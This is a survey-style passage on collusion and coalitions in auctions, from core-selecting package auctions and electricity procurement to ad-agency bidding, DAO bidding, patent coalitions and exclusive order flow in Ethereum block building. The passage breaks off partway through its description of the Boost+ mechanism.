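### Core-selecting auctions

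Day and Milgrom (2007), in *Core-Selecting Package Auctions*, gave up full truthfulness to deal with both bidding under false names and low revenue. In their example, one bidder will pay 10 for two identical items together, and two others each value a single item at 10. VCG gives the items to the two single-item bidders for nothing. The seller could collect 10 by disqualifying either of them.

Their remedy uses the core, an idea from the theory of cooperative games. For any group S that includes the seller, let w(S) be the greatest total value its members could create by trading only with one another. The utilities π of the seller and bidders are in the core if they add up to the greatest total value that everyone together could create, and if

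$$\sum_{i \in S} \pi_i \ge w(S) \quad \text{for every group } S.$$

An outcome is in the core if no group can leave the auction and do better on its own. In the example, the seller and the first bidder could create a value of 10 together, so the two winners must pay at least 10 between them. A core-selecting auction always chooses an outcome in the core according to the reported values. One example is an auction in which every winner pays their own bid.

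Day and Milgrom proved that, among auctions that are efficient for the reported values, core-selecting auctions are exactly those in which nobody can use false names to earn more than their truthful VCG utility. A bidder's VCG utility is w(N) − w(N without the bidder), where N is everyone and w is the most value a group can create. If a bidder's false names together earn no more than this, everyone else must together get at least what they could create on their own, which is the core condition.

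The core condition also prevents losers from overbidding together. If bidders 2 and 3 in the licence example each bid $2 billion, they must now pay at least $2 billion in total for licences worth $1 billion to them.

Winners can still collude in a core-selecting auction. In the identical-units example, the VCG payments of 6 each are already in the core, so the auction may charge them, while the merged firm pays only 6. The two bidders in Yokoo's example can also still pay nothing by bidding only on their favourite goods.

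Under core pricing, truthful bidding is no longer guaranteed to be best for an individual bidder. Core payments from bidders 1 and 2 must total at least 10, because the rival values X and Y together at 10. Among the core payments with the lowest total, a common rule picks those closest to the VCG prices, so each bidder pays 5. If bidder 1 reports 4.01 instead of 6, the pair still wins and bidder 1 pays about 4. If both report 4.01, the rival wins, even though the pair values the items at 12 and the rival at 10.

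Day and Milgrom showed that the most a bidder can gain by misreporting in a core-selecting auction is the difference between their VCG utility and their utility from truthful bidding. For bidder 1 that is 2 − 1 = 1. Subtracting their VCG utility from every bid is a best reply, so a bidder can't do better by using false names than by bidding under one name. A core outcome is bidder-optimal if no other core outcome is better for some bidder and worse for none. Day and Milgrom also proved that no core-selecting auction gives every bidder a smaller incentive to misreport than one that chooses a bidder-optimal outcome. When the VCG outcome is in the core, such an auction selects it, and truthful bidding is best for each bidder as long as the others are truthful.

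A seller who knows more about the bidders can sometimes get both truthful bidding and payments in the core. If bidders 1 and 2 are each known to value their item at 5 or more, the seller can charge each of them 5 without giving them a reason to misreport, and the total of 10 is in the core. If the lowest possible value were 4.50, the same method would collect only 9. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) proves that when these payments are not in the core, every core-selecting auction gives some bidder a reason to misreport, and it offers a payment rule that minimises the bidders' total gain from misreporting.

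Other work has weakened the case for core-selecting auctions. Day and Milgrom argued that if the seller collects the lowest revenue in the core, higher bids can never reduce that revenue, so the seller has no reason to disqualify any bidder. Lamy (2010), in *Core-selecting package auctions*, showed that with three or more goods, no bidder-optimal core-selecting auction guarantees for all possible values that higher bids never reduce revenue. Bids are also hard to predict. *Understanding the Relationship Between Core Constraints and Core-Selecting Payment Rules* (2022) reports that equilibria with underbidding always exist, and that Beck and Ott found equilibria consisting entirely of overbids in auctions that minimise revenue within the core.

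A deeper difficulty is that the auction uses reported values, so if bidders shade their bids, the outcome may not be in the core for their true values. *On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions* (Goeree and Lien, 2016) shows that no auction solves this problem in general when values are private. Two theorems in Ausubel and Milgrom's paper explain why. If values are independent, no efficient auction in which losers pay nothing earns more on average than VCG. But whenever the VCG outcome is outside the core, every core outcome gives the seller more than VCG does. If that sometimes happens, an auction that always reached the core for the true values would have to earn more on average than VCG, which the first theorem rules out.

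### Buying from suppliers

The same problems arise when a buyer purchases from several suppliers. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (Karaca, Sessa and colleagues, 2018), a study of electricity markets, gives an example in which a buyer needs 800 megawatts. Supplier 1 can provide 400 for $100, supplier 2 can provide 400 for $400, and supplier 3 offers only the full 800, for $600. VCG pays the first two $200 and $500, which together is more than supplier 3 asked for. If suppliers 1 and 2 both bid zero, each receives $600, and their joint profit rises from $200 to $700. A single supplier who could provide all 800 for $700 would lose the auction by bidding truthfully, but could gain $500 by placing the same two zero bids under two names.

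Karaca and colleagues call an auction coalition-proof if losing bidders cannot gain by misreporting together and nobody can gain by bidding under false names. They proved that VCG outcomes are in the core for every set of bids and bidders exactly when the buyer's minimum cost is supermodular, meaning that a supplier never saves the buyer more when more suppliers take part. They also proved that VCG is coalition-proof under this condition. The minimum cost in the example is not supermodular, because supplier 1 saves the buyer nothing if supplier 3 is the only other bidder but saves $100 if supplier 2 also bids.

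For a single good, it is enough that each extra unit costs every supplier at least as much as the one before. In the example, the condition would hold if supplier 3 also offered 400 megawatts for $300. If everyone bid truthfully, suppliers 1 and 3 would win, and supplier 1 would gain $200. If suppliers 1 and 2 bid zero, they would receive $300 each, and their joint profit would be only $100.

When an auction covers several types of good, whether suppliers can gain by colluding also depends on the buyer's requirements. Suppose a buyer needs 100 megawatts each of types B and C, and 100 megawatts of type A can replace both. One supplier offers A for $500, two offer B for $350 and $400, and two offer C for $250 and $400. If these bids are honest, the supplier of A wins under VCG and receives $600. If the cheaper suppliers of B and C both bid zero instead, they win and receive $400 each, for a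 joint profit of $200. If A could replace either B or C but not both at once, those two suppliers would win with honest bids and could not gain by colluding. To rule out such gains in general, the buyer's requirements must have a polymatroid structure. Power networks usually lack this structure because each line can carry only so much power.

Core-selecting payments are coalition-proof without any of these conditions. Computing them can take a long time, because the number of possible groups doubles with every additional winner. A Swiss auction for power reserves in 2014 had 28 winners, and checking every group would have taken 68 years. Karaca and colleagues instead started from the VCG payments, looked for the group with the strongest objection, adjusted the payments to satisfy it, and repeated. This took four rounds and about 11 minutes. With the same bids, suppliers would have received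 2.53 million francs under VCG, 2.44 million under the core-selecting rule and 2.29 million if each had been paid its bid. But suppliers would bid differently under each rule, so these figures don't show which would cost the buyer least.

In *Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets* (2018), Karaca and Kamgarpour proved that an auction is core-selecting exactly when it produces prices at which the buyer and every supplier would choose the trades the auction selects. Locational marginal pricing, which many electricity markets use, meets this condition. But suppliers can raise those prices by inflating their bids or holding back capacity. Karaca and Kamgarpour also note that no auction can stop all the suppliers from raising their bids together, and that collusion is a particular risk in electricity markets because the same companies compete day after day.

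### How colluders divide the gain

Even when a coalition can profit, its members must agree on how to share the money. Bachrach, Zadimoghaddam and Key (2011), in *A Cooperative Approach to Collusion in Auctions*, studied this problem for VCG auctions of identical units, assuming that colluders know everyone's values and can make binding agreements.

If each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the last, the colluders' best plan has the effect of a merger. They calculate how many units they would win by bidding honestly, and one of them bids the coalition's highest values for that many units while the others bid 0. That member then distributes the units among the colluders, who settle payments among themselves.

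Bachrach and colleagues proved that such a coalition can always share its gain so that no smaller group of its members would do better by colluding alone. One way is to pay each member their Shapley value, which is the average amount they add to the coalition's total utility over every order in which the members could join. If A, B and C, with values of 10, 7 and 4, all collude in a second-price auction, A gets the item for nothing, so they have 10 to share. Their Shapley values are about 5.83, 2.83 and 1.33. A and B receive 8.67 between them, more than the 6 they could make by colluding without C.

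Colluders cannot always divide their gain so that no smaller group would do better on its own. This problem can arise when a buyer uses VCG to purchase a route through a network in which a different seller owns each link. Bachrach and colleagues suggest that this may make collusion less likely. The problem does not arise if all the colluders own links on the cheapest route, or all own links on a single alternative to it. If every possible route includes a colluder's link, the colluders can demand any price.

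## Agents that bid for several buyers

Advertisers on search engines often leave the bidding to an agency, and one agency may serve several rivals. Suppose A, B and C value a single ad slot at 10, 7 and 4, and A and B use the same agency. In a second-price auction, the agency can cut A's price from 7 to 4 by bidding 0 for B, just as a bidding ring of A and B would. But A and B have made no agreement and may not know that they share an agency. The agency also doesn't have to work out their values, as a ring would, because clients tell it what a click is worth to them.

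Decarolis and Rovigatti (2019), in *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, note that this is legal in the United States and the European Union because the agency is an independent company that decides for itself how to bid. It could become illegal if the advertisers hired the same agency to coordinate their prices.

### Several slots on one page

Search pages have several ad slots, and higher ones get more clicks. In a generalized second-price auction, which Google, Bing and Yahoo have used, the highest bidder gets the top slot, the second-highest bidder gets the next slot, and so on, and each pays the next-highest bid per click. Facebook has used VCG.

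*Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) compares VCG with the generalized second-price auction. In its main example, advertisers 1 to 5 value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and four slots bring 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. Everyone bids truthfully under VCG, but truthful bidding is not a dominant strategy under the generalized second-price rule. Economists usually assume that each advertiser in a generalized second-price auction bids just enough to be indifferent between its own slot and the one above at a price equal to its own bid. Advertiser 2 therefore bids 3.15. It gains 10 × (4 − 2.30) = 17 in the second slot, where it pays advertiser 3's bid of 2.30, and would also gain 20 × (4 − 3.15) = 17 in the first slot at a price of 3.15.

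Suppose one agency bids for advertisers 1 and 3. Under VCG, it lowers advertiser 3's bid from 3 to just above 2, the lowest bid that keeps the third slot. Under the generalized second-price rule, it lowers that bid from 2.30 to just above 1.60. That bid sets the price only for advertiser 2, who is not a client. But the cheaper second slot gives advertiser 2 less reason to compete for the top one, so it lowers its bid to 2.80, which is the price advertiser 1 pays.

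| | Advertiser 1 pays | Advertiser 2 pays | Advertisers 3 and 4 pay | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agency, either format | 63 | 23 | 10 | 96 |
| Agency, VCG | 58 | 18 | 10 | 86 |
| Agency, generalized second-price | 56 | 16 | 10 | 82 |

Decarolis and colleagues proved that VCG still puts the ads in the efficient order when an agency bids for several advertisers. If the agency also keeps the efficient order under the generalized second-price (GSP) rule, the seller never earns more under GSP than under VCG. If the agency doesn't keep that order, GSP can also become inefficient. The model assumes that everyone knows all the values, that the agency maximises its clients' total profit, and that clients cannot pay one another.

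Clients can also leave the agency. In another example, the agency could raise its clients' total profit from 650 to 655 by moving one of them down a slot. That client would then earn 145, less than the 150 it could earn by bidding alone, so the agency leaves it where it is, which keeps VCG efficient.

An agency can reduce revenue more with low-ranked clients than with high-ranked ones, because under VCG each bid affects the price of every slot above it. Competition between agencies doesn't reliably help. If one agency represents advertisers 1 and 4 and another represents 2 and 5, the second agency wants to bid 0 for advertiser 5, and the first then wants to bid almost 0 for advertiser 4. The second agency can then win a better slot for advertiser 5 by bidding slightly more. If the first agency bids enough for advertiser 4 to prevent this, the second goes back to bidding 0, and the cycle starts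 again. Similar cycles in the early first-price ad auctions helped push search engines towards the generalized second-price rule.

### Evidence from Google's keyword auctions

Decarolis and Rovigatti studied nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions from 2014 to 2017. They combined the search data with a directory of about 6,000 large US advertisers and their agencies. Seven networks owned most of the big agencies, and the four largest networks handled about 70% of search volume.

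They defined markets by grouping keywords by meaning and then by which advertisers bid on them. The average market had 37 keywords and four advertisers. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of clicks held by each network or independent agency. The index reaches 10,000 when one of them has all the clicks.

Comparing more and less concentrated markets could mislead, because a keyword that suddenly becomes popular may attract both higher bids and a specialist agency. The study therefore relied on 21 acquisitions of agencies by networks. If a network with 10% of the clicks in a market buys an agency with 12%, the concentration index should rise by 2 × 10 × 12 = 240 points. The price of a click in one market is unlikely to be the reason a network buys an agency active in hundreds, so this predicted rise is a plausible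 source of variation in concentration that the price did not cause.

In the markets that these acquisitions affected, the index rose by 245 points on average, and the estimates imply that this reduced Google's revenue by 11.3%. Based on the standard error, the range is roughly 5% to 17%. A simple regression gives about half the main estimate.

The same method shows that the average price per click fell by about 3%, with no clear change in the number of keywords or searches. A 3% fall in price alone cannot explain an 11% fall in revenue. Prices may have fallen more on the keywords that earn the most, or the number of searches may also have fallen by an amount too small to detect in such noisy data.

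Agencies can reduce competition without lowering a client's bid. After a merger, advertisers bid less often on the brand names of rivals. An agency could also show two clients' ads in different postcodes or at different times of day, so that the clients never compete in the same auction.

The estimates leave out Google's response. In 2017 it introduced higher reserve prices that varied by keyword, and it has also cut the number of ad slots. Decarolis and Rovigatti point out that such measures can hurt the wrong advertisers, because small advertisers who don't share an agency with a rival may have to pay more or lose their slots.

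### When the seller doesn't know who shares an intermediary

A seller who knew which bidders shared an agency could design an auction for that arrangement, but the same auction might do very badly under another. Suppose a seller has 100 units and there are 100 buyers who each want one, with values spread uniformly between 0 and 12. If one intermediary buys for all of them and maximises their joint utility, the seller can offer all the units as a single bundle. The buyers' total value is almost always close to 600, so a price of 520 would earn about 515 on average. If the buyers bid separately, none of them would pay 520 for the bundle, since each wants only one unit, and the seller would earn nothing. A price of 6 per unit would earn about 300 in both cases.

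Aggarwal and colleagues proved that a single price per unit can guarantee a fixed share of the greatest possible total value, however the buyers are grouped. With n buyers and k units, the price is the expected highest value among n/k buyers (rounded up), and the seller draws lots if more than k buyers accept. With 12 buyers, 4 units and the same range of values, the price is the expected highest of three values, which is 9. If the intermediaries buy for every client willing to pay 9, the seller earns 24.9 on average, or 64% of the greatest possible total.

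Intermediaries that want a profit will add a mark-up. One that can buy at 9 maximizes its profit by charging its clients at least 10.50, which halves the number of willing buyers and reduces the seller's revenue to 13.4.

The proof requires that buyers' values come independently from one known distribution, and that an intermediary can always refuse to buy, never gains more than the total its clients could gain, and buys for at least some fixed fraction of the clients willing to pay the price. The guarantee is 23% of the greatest possible value when intermediaries add no mark-up and about 9% when each adds its most profitable mark-up. These figures hold if n is a multiple of k and the distribution has a monotone hazard rate, which roughly means that very high values are no more common than under an exponential distribution. The guarantee shrinks towards zero as very high values become more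 common.

### One intermediary who controls every bid

Liu, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Item Auctions with a Monopolist Intermediary*, study auctions in which every bid must pass through an intermediary. They had in mind blockchains and the platforms that AI agents may increasingly use to buy things. The intermediary sells one bidder the exclusive right to decide which bids reach the seller.

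Under this assumption, any auction without randomness turns into a posted price. The bidder who buys the right submits the set of bids that wins the item at the lowest price. In a second-price auction with a reserve of 6, for example, they bid 6 for themselves and zero for everyone else, so no competing bid raises the price above 6.

The intermediary then treats the seller's price as its cost and runs the auction that maximises its own profit. Suppose there is one bidder, whose value is uniform between 0 and 12, and the seller's price is 6. The intermediary charges a further 3 for access, so the bidder buys only if they value the item at 9 or more, which has probability 1/4. On average, the seller earns 1.50 and the intermediary 0.75. Without the intermediary, the seller would charge 6 and earn 3 on average, so the two mark-ups reduce total profit from 3 to 2.25.

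With three such bidders, the seller's best price is about 6.79, which earns 3.53. The seller would earn 5.67 against a ring of all three, because a ring buys whenever one of its members values the item above the price, while the intermediary sells only to a bidder whose value covers both the price and its fee.

The seller can lose almost all revenue when very high values are common. Suppose a single bidder's value exceeds x with probability $1/x^{1.1}$ for any x from 1 up to some enormous limit. Without an intermediary, the seller can charge 1, always sell, and earn 1. With an intermediary, the seller's best price is still 1, but the intermediary adds 10. The item then sells about 7% of the time, so the seller earns 0.07 and the intermediary 0.72. As the exponent approaches 1, the seller's revenue falls to zero and the intermediary's rises to 1. Liu and colleagues thereby showed that when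 one intermediary controls access, no auction can guarantee the seller a fixed share of revenue for all such distributions, which answered a question Aggarwal and colleagues had left open.

If the distributions of bidders' values have a monotone hazard rate, a posted price guarantees the seller at least 23% of the revenue possible without an intermediary when all the values come from the same distribution, and at least 14% when they don't. Randomising does not help the seller.

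These results assume that the seller commits to an auction first. If the intermediary commits first, it can secure a similar share when values come from one such distribution, but the seller may get almost nothing. For example, if everyone knows that the only bidder values the item at 10, the intermediary can charge 9.99 and leave the seller 0.01. If both choose at the same time, both can do far worse than if either had committed first, because each may set a high price expecting the other to do the same.

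### Groups that bid openly as one

Some groups bid together to share what they buy. In November 2021, more than 17,000 people pooled about $47 million in an online organisation called ConstitutionDAO to bid for an original copy of the US Constitution at Sotheby's. Such a group has to turn its members' reported values into one bid and, if it wins, divide the cost. If every member gets access and pays an equal share, members have a reason to report low values and let others raise the bid.

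In *Monotonic Preference Aggregation Mechanisms for Buying a Shareable Resource*, Kamble and Walrand (2018) solve this problem for a resource that members divide among themselves, such as radio spectrum. Their method resembles the cost-sharing rules in which the organiser drops people who refuse to pay their share.

1. The group fixes in advance how each possible subset of members would divide the resource and the payment, for example equally.
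2. Each member reports what every fraction of the resource is worth to them.
3. The group works out the most that all the members could pay together without anyone paying more than their share is worth. It then drops whoever limited this amount and repeats the calculation until nobody is left.
4. The group bids the highest of these amounts. If it wins, the earliest (and so largest) of these sets of members that can afford the price shares the resource and the cost.

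In their example, a fraction x of the resource is worth x to buyer 1, √x to buyer 2 and ln(1 + x) to buyer 3. Buyers who share the resource get equal fractions and pay equal amounts. All three together can pay at most 0.86, while buyers 1 and 2 can pay 1, so the group bids 1. If the highest rival bid is 0.60, all three share the resource and pay 0.20 each. If it is 0.90, buyer 3 would have to pay 0.30 for a third that is worth 0.29, so buyers 1 and 2 take half each and pay 0.45 each.

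Kamble and Walrand proved that this method is strongly group strategyproof if the shares satisfy a monotonicity condition and the seller uses a second-price auction or another deterministic strategyproof auction. Buyers can still gain by misreporting if they can pay each other. At a price of 0.60, buyers 1 and 2 would together gain about 0.096 if buyer 3 dropped out, and buyer 3 would lose about 0.088. Buyers 1 and 2 could therefore pay 0.09 to buyer 3 to report no interest.

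*When Bidders Are DAOs* (Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden, 2023) studies goods that every member of a group can use fully, such as a copy of the US Constitution. Each group bids the largest amount that some of its members would split equally, given their reported values, and the seller runs a second-price auction among the groups. Members who don't pay get no access. These rules make truthful reporting a dominant strategy for every member.

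To keep its members truthful, a group often bids much less than their total value. If four members value the item at 12, 6, 4 and 3, their total value is 25, but the most they can raise in equal shares is 12. A lone rival with a value of 12.50 would therefore win. In the worst case, the best possible total value is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/ℓ times what the auction achieves, where ℓ is the size of the largest group. For a group of 17,000, this factor is about 10. Bahrani and colleagues proved that no truthful method that treats equal members equally can guarantee a better result.

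They also showed that combining a truthful auction with a truthful way of dividing the cost doesn't always produce a truthful mechanism. Suppose two members each value the item at 6, and the group bids the average of their reports. If a rival bids 8, the group loses, although each member would be willing to pay 4, half the price. A member who reports 10.50 raises the group's bid to 8.25, so the group wins and that member gains 2.

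The method also works for several items if each member values a set of items at the sum of their values for each one. If each member can use only one item, no truthful method can guarantee more than 1/n of the greatest possible value, where n is the total number of participants. A truthful method must sometimes give every item to one group, and the seller can't tell whether that group is one person or many.

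### Patents and the size of coalitions

Joint bidding can raise the seller's revenue when all members of the group can use what the group buys. In 2011 the bankrupt telecoms company Nortel sold its patents in an ascending auction and let bidders team up during the auction. Apple joined a consortium that included Microsoft and Sony, Intel joined Google, and the price rose from an opening bid of $900 million to $4.5 billion.

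*Patent Auctions and Bidding Coalitions* (Asker, Baccara and Lee, 2021) models a patent with n different applications. Firms form coalitions before they learn their values, and the coalitions then bid in a second-price auction. A coalition's value is the sum of its members' values, but at most n members can use the patent, because additional users would compete the profits away.

Suppose there are four firms, two applications, and values uniformly distributed between 0 and 12. A coalition with more than two members picks two at random to use the patent, and on average all its members share its gain equally.

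| Coalitions | Seller's average revenue | Average value to the winner | Average gain per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate firms | 7.20 | 9.60 | 0.60 |
| Two pairs | 9.20 | 14.80 | 1.40 |
| Three firms against one | 5.50 | 12.50 | 2.17 each for the three, 0.50 for the other |
| All four together | 0 | 12.00 | 3.00 |

Two pairs are best for the seller and create the most value, but they don't last. A firm that leaves its pair to join the other raises its average gain from 1.40 to 2.17 because the move weakens the only rival, even though it adds nothing to the new coalition's value. The firm left behind then gains by joining too, and the seller gets nothing. Asker and colleagues show that the seller can prevent this by limiting coalitions to n members, which makes the outcome with the highest revenue and total value the only stable one.

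A coalition might instead learn all its members' values and choose the two members with the highest. In the example, a coalition of all four would then create an average value of 16.80, the highest possible, and the seller would still get nothing. Even if the patent has only one application, the only stable outcome is a single coalition of all the firms.

The model assumes that a coalition knows its members' values. If a coalition had to give its members a reason to reveal their values, it could not always bid their full total. The group with values of 12, 6, 4 and 3, for example, could not.

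Sellers can also keep the patent and auction n licences to individual firms. In the example, selling two licences at the third-highest bid earns 9.60 on average, slightly more than selling the patent to one of two pairs. In simulations with a wide range of distributions, Asker and colleagues found that selling licences usually earned more. Selling the patent did best when the patent had many applications and a few firms valued it far more than the rest.

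## Integration between intermediaries in block building

An advertising agency can lower a price by holding back a client's bid. When bids pass through two layers of intermediaries, a firm in the first layer can also lower the price by giving its bid to only one firm in the second layer. This is called integration. Much of the evidence on it comes from the market for blocks on Ethereum, a blockchain on which people trade and lend digital tokens.

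### The market for blocks

Ethereum adds a block of transactions to its public record every 12 seconds. For each block, the protocol randomly picks one of the participants who maintain the record as the proposer, who decides which transactions go in and in what order. The order can be worth a lot of money. If somebody is about to buy enough of a token to push up its price, a trader can profit at their expense by buying just before and selling just after. Traders also race to buy tokens that are cheaper on an Ethereum exchange than elsewhere.

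Searchers are firms that look for such opportunities. A searcher packs transactions into a bundle and sends it to builders, offering a payment if the bundle goes into the block. A builder combines bundles with ordinary transactions into a full block and bids to have the proposer use it. The bidding is open, so the builder with the most valuable block need only pay slightly more than the runner-up's block is worth. The auction runs on software called MEV-Boost, where MEV stands for maximal extractable value, the money to be made by choosing and ordering transactions. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MEV-Boost accounted for more than 92.5% of blocks as of December 2025.

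### Hiding a bundle from rival builders

Suppose a searcher has a bundle worth 5 and offers 3 for its inclusion, so the searcher gains 2 if the bundle is included. Builder A has other orders that pay 10, and builder B has other orders that pay 9.

| Searcher sends the bundle to | A's block | B's block | Proposer receives | Winning builder's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both builders | 13 | 12 | 12 | 1 (A) |
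| A only | 13 | 9 | 9 | 4 (A) |
| B only | 10 | 12 | 10 | 2 (B) |

If the searcher sends the bundle to both builders, the searcher and A together gain 3. If only A gets it, they gain 6, and the extra 3 comes from the proposer. A initially receives the whole increase, so it has to share some with the searcher, usually through a private rebate.

B could also profit from an exclusive deal, which would raise its joint gain with the searcher from 2 to 4, but the winning block would then contain B's orders instead of A's better ones. Exclusive deals can also waste space by leaving out a bundle that would have fit. If A and B each have an exclusive bundle that pays 3, A wins with a block worth 13, although a block with both bundles would have paid 16.

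A searcher with a small bundle has less reason to give it to a single builder. If the bundle pays 0.50 and the searcher gives it only to B, A wins the auction and the searcher gets nothing. Searchers who can't tell which builder will win do better by sending such bundles to every builder.

### What an integrated builder can do that others cannot

The example fixed the searcher's payment at 3, but in practice a searcher has to choose it without knowing what rivals will offer. *Structural Advantages for Integrated Builders in MEV-Boost* (Pai and Resnick, 2023) compares an independent searcher with one that runs its own builder. The independent searcher is in effect bidding in a first-price auction, because the builder keeps the payment even if a lower one would have been enough. The integrated searcher can wait for the open auction among builders, bid up to the full value and stop as soon as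 the others drop out, so it is like a bidder in a second-price auction.

Suppose one independent searcher competes with one integrated rival, and their opportunities are worth anything from 0 to 12 with equal likelihood. An independent searcher with an opportunity worth 9 does best to offer 4.50. It wins 37.5% of the time and gains 1.69 on average. If it were integrated, it would win 75% of the time and gain 3.38. In general, with n integrated rivals and uniform values, a lone independent searcher offers n/(n+1) of its value and keeps only

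$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^n$$

of the gain it would have had as an integrated builder. This is a half with one rival and about 42% with three. The item also sometimes goes to the wrong bidder, since an integrated rival with an opportunity worth 5 beats the independent searcher with 9.

Integration also saves time, which matters when prices are moving. Suppose a trade is worth 10 now and is equally likely to be worth 11 or 9 a second later. A slow bidder has to bid now, while a fast one can wait, outbid the slow bidder if the trade is worth 11, and stay out if it is worth 9. A slow bid of 9.50 then wins only when the trade is worth 9. In Pai and Resnick's model, the value can fall to any level above zero, so slow bidders offer nothing and the fast one always wins. If the fast bidder in the example gets to bid last only half the time, two competing slow bidders can offer up to 9.67 without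 losing money on average.

Some of this advantage improves efficiency. Suppose B has orders that pay 14 instead of 9. If the searcher and A are separate firms, A can bid only 13, because the searcher keeps 2 of the bundle's value. If they merge, they can bid 15 and win with the more valuable block. Economists call this the elimination of a double mark-up. Podwol and Raskovich (2021), in the US Justice Department paper *Analyzing Vertical Mergers with Auctions Upstream*, discuss how to measure this benefit alongside the harm when a merged firm raises its rivals' costs.

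*Vertical Integration in Auction Markets* (Onderstal and van Oosten, 2025) models a merger between an auctioneer and one of the bidders. After the merger, the auctioneer invests more in the quality of what it sells, and the merging parties gain while the other bidders lose. If the auctioneer is a platform and the bidders are sellers on it, the merger can either raise or lower consumer welfare and total welfare.

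### Evidence from Ethereum

In late 2022, no builder built more than 20% of Ethereum's blocks. By September 2024, Titan and Beaverbuild built 87.7% of them. Beaverbuild has since moved to BuilderNet, a group of three operators that share orders inside secure hardware. According to *No Place to Hide* (2026), a study of attacks on privately sent transactions, Titan built 47.7% of blocks between November 2025 and April 2026, Quasar 15.0%, and the three BuilderNet operators together 24.5%. In an undated one-day count by MEV Watch, a site that monitors censorship on Ethereum, Titan built 53.3%, Quasar 20.6% and BuilderNet 10.7%.

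Searchers rarely announce exclusive deals, so researchers infer them from payments. A searcher that sends its bundles to every builder should make about half its payments in Titan's blocks if Titan makes half the blocks. Zhang, Liu and colleagues turned this idea into a score for each order flow, which they defined as all the transactions that call the same program:

$$E = \sum_t \sqrt{R_t}\,\sum_i p_{t,i}\,\log\frac{p_{t,i}}{s_{t,i}}.$$

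$R_t$ is the total payment from the flow in week t, $p_{t,i}$ is the share paid to builder i, and $s_{t,i}$ is builder i's share of all blocks. The inner sum is zero if each builder's share of payments equals its share of blocks. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 if a builder with half the blocks gets every payment, and 2.30 if that builder has a tenth of the blocks. The square root keeps small flows, whose pattern may be due to chance, from scoring highly.

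Zhang, Liu and colleagues classified 75 of 164,249 flows between September 2023 and August 2025 as exclusive, and these 75 brought in 71% of the builders' revenue from trading. Their list of exclusive flows probably contains some mistakes, since their best cut-off scored 0.78 out of 1 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, when tested on 175 flows of known type.

More recent data show a similar pattern. Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026, *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II*) found that Titan built about half the blocks but kept 80–85% of what all builders retained after paying proposers. Part of that money later goes back to searchers as rebates, so it is not all profit. Of the seven largest payers of priority fees, four appeared to send their orders only to Titan and one only to a smaller builder, bobTheBuilder. But the largest payer, a searcher known as jaredfromsubway, sent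 orders to all the main builders. Rosenmayr and Samadi's firm has invested in Titan's parent company, although their data are public.

It is harder to establish whether exclusive deals caused the market to become so concentrated. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) found a feedback loop between Titan and Kayle, a searcher that works only with Titan. Payments from Kayle raised Titan's market share, and a higher share brought Titan more of Kayle's orders. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that the leading builders' shares rose and fell with their exclusive revenue until October 2024, but that this link then weakened. One smaller builder did not grow even though it received 97.4% of the volume of an order flow that paid 5,715 ETH (Ethereum's currency). They concluded that exclusive deals accelerated the concentration, but that its root cause was the design of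 the market. However, their evidence is a day-to-day correlation, which would also weaken if the big builders' partnerships had become stable but still mattered.

Mazorra, Pan and Schlegel (2026), in *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets*, disagree that integration is a problem in practice. They write that searcher-builder integration "has never materialized in reality" and that Titan, BuilderNet and Quasar do no searching of their own. They call a builder integrated only if it is also a searcher, which excludes exclusive deals between separate firms. Even under this definition, their claim is more accurate now than it was in the past. The trading firm SCP ran Beaverbuild, and Wintermute ran rsync, which was among the three largest builders before it closed in December 2025. Wintermute now appears to send its orders only to Titan.

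BuilderNet's history suggests that builders can't end exclusive deals just by agreeing to share. Beaverbuild and Titan each had about 40% of the market when Beaverbuild moved to BuilderNet. The trading bot Maestro, which had favoured Beaverbuild, first followed it to BuilderNet but by early 2026 preferred Titan. Rosenmayr and Samadi blame BuilderNet's technical limits, such as slower bidding and a ban on proprietary software.

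A planned upgrade called Glamsterdam will let builders send sealed first-price bids through Ethereum itself, and Mazorra and colleagues predict that this will push the whole market towards first-price bidding. First-price bidding would not remove the reason to hide a bundle, because if A knows that B doesn't have the searcher's bundle, A can safely bid just above 9 instead of just above 12.

### What integration-resistance requires

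*Boost+* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a replacement for MEV-Boost that is meant to be integration-resistant. It defines a mechanism as integration-resistant if no pair of a searcher and a builder can raise its joint utility by integrating. A searcher integrates with a builder if its bundle works as intended in that builder's blocks but does nothing in anyone else's.

| Property | Who acts together | What they do | What must not rise |
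|---|---|---|---|
| Weak group strategyproofness | Any coalition | Misreport values | Every member's utility |
| Strong group strategyproofness | Any coalition | Misreport values | Some member's utility, with none falling |
| Bribe-proofness | Two participants | One misreports and the other pays for it | Their joint utility |
| Integration-resistance | A searcher and a builder | Hide a bundle from all other builders | Their joint utility |

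An auction can have one of these properties without the others. The open auction between builders A and B is weakly group strategyproof for them, for the same reason as a second-price auction. But it is not integration-resistant, because the searcher is not a bidder and can still change B's block by withholding a bundle.

Conversely, suppose that one fixed program builds every block and charges searchers VCG prices. Searchers then have nobody to integrate with, but a searcher can still pay a rival to bid 0, as in any second-price auction.

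Hiding a bundle can reduce a builder's revenue more than bidding zero on it. Suppose bundle 1 pays 40 if it runs first and 100 if it runs after bundle 2, while bundle 2 pays 50 if it runs first and 80 if it runs after bundle 1. If the owner of bundle 1 bids zero, a builder can still put it first and collect 80 from bundle 2, but if the owner hides it, the builder can collect only 50. A rule that makes truthful bidding best for searchers therefore does not by itself prevent integration.

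### How Boost+ works

In Boost+, builders submit programs instead of blocks. Secure hardware runs all the programs on the same set of bundles, so no builder learns what the bundles contain. The programs can choose and reorder bundles but can't add any of their own.

1. The mechanism sets aside the conflict-free bundles, whose results neither affect nor depend on any other bundle.
2. A built-in program, the baseline algorithm, looks for the block with the highest total bid among the remaining bundles.
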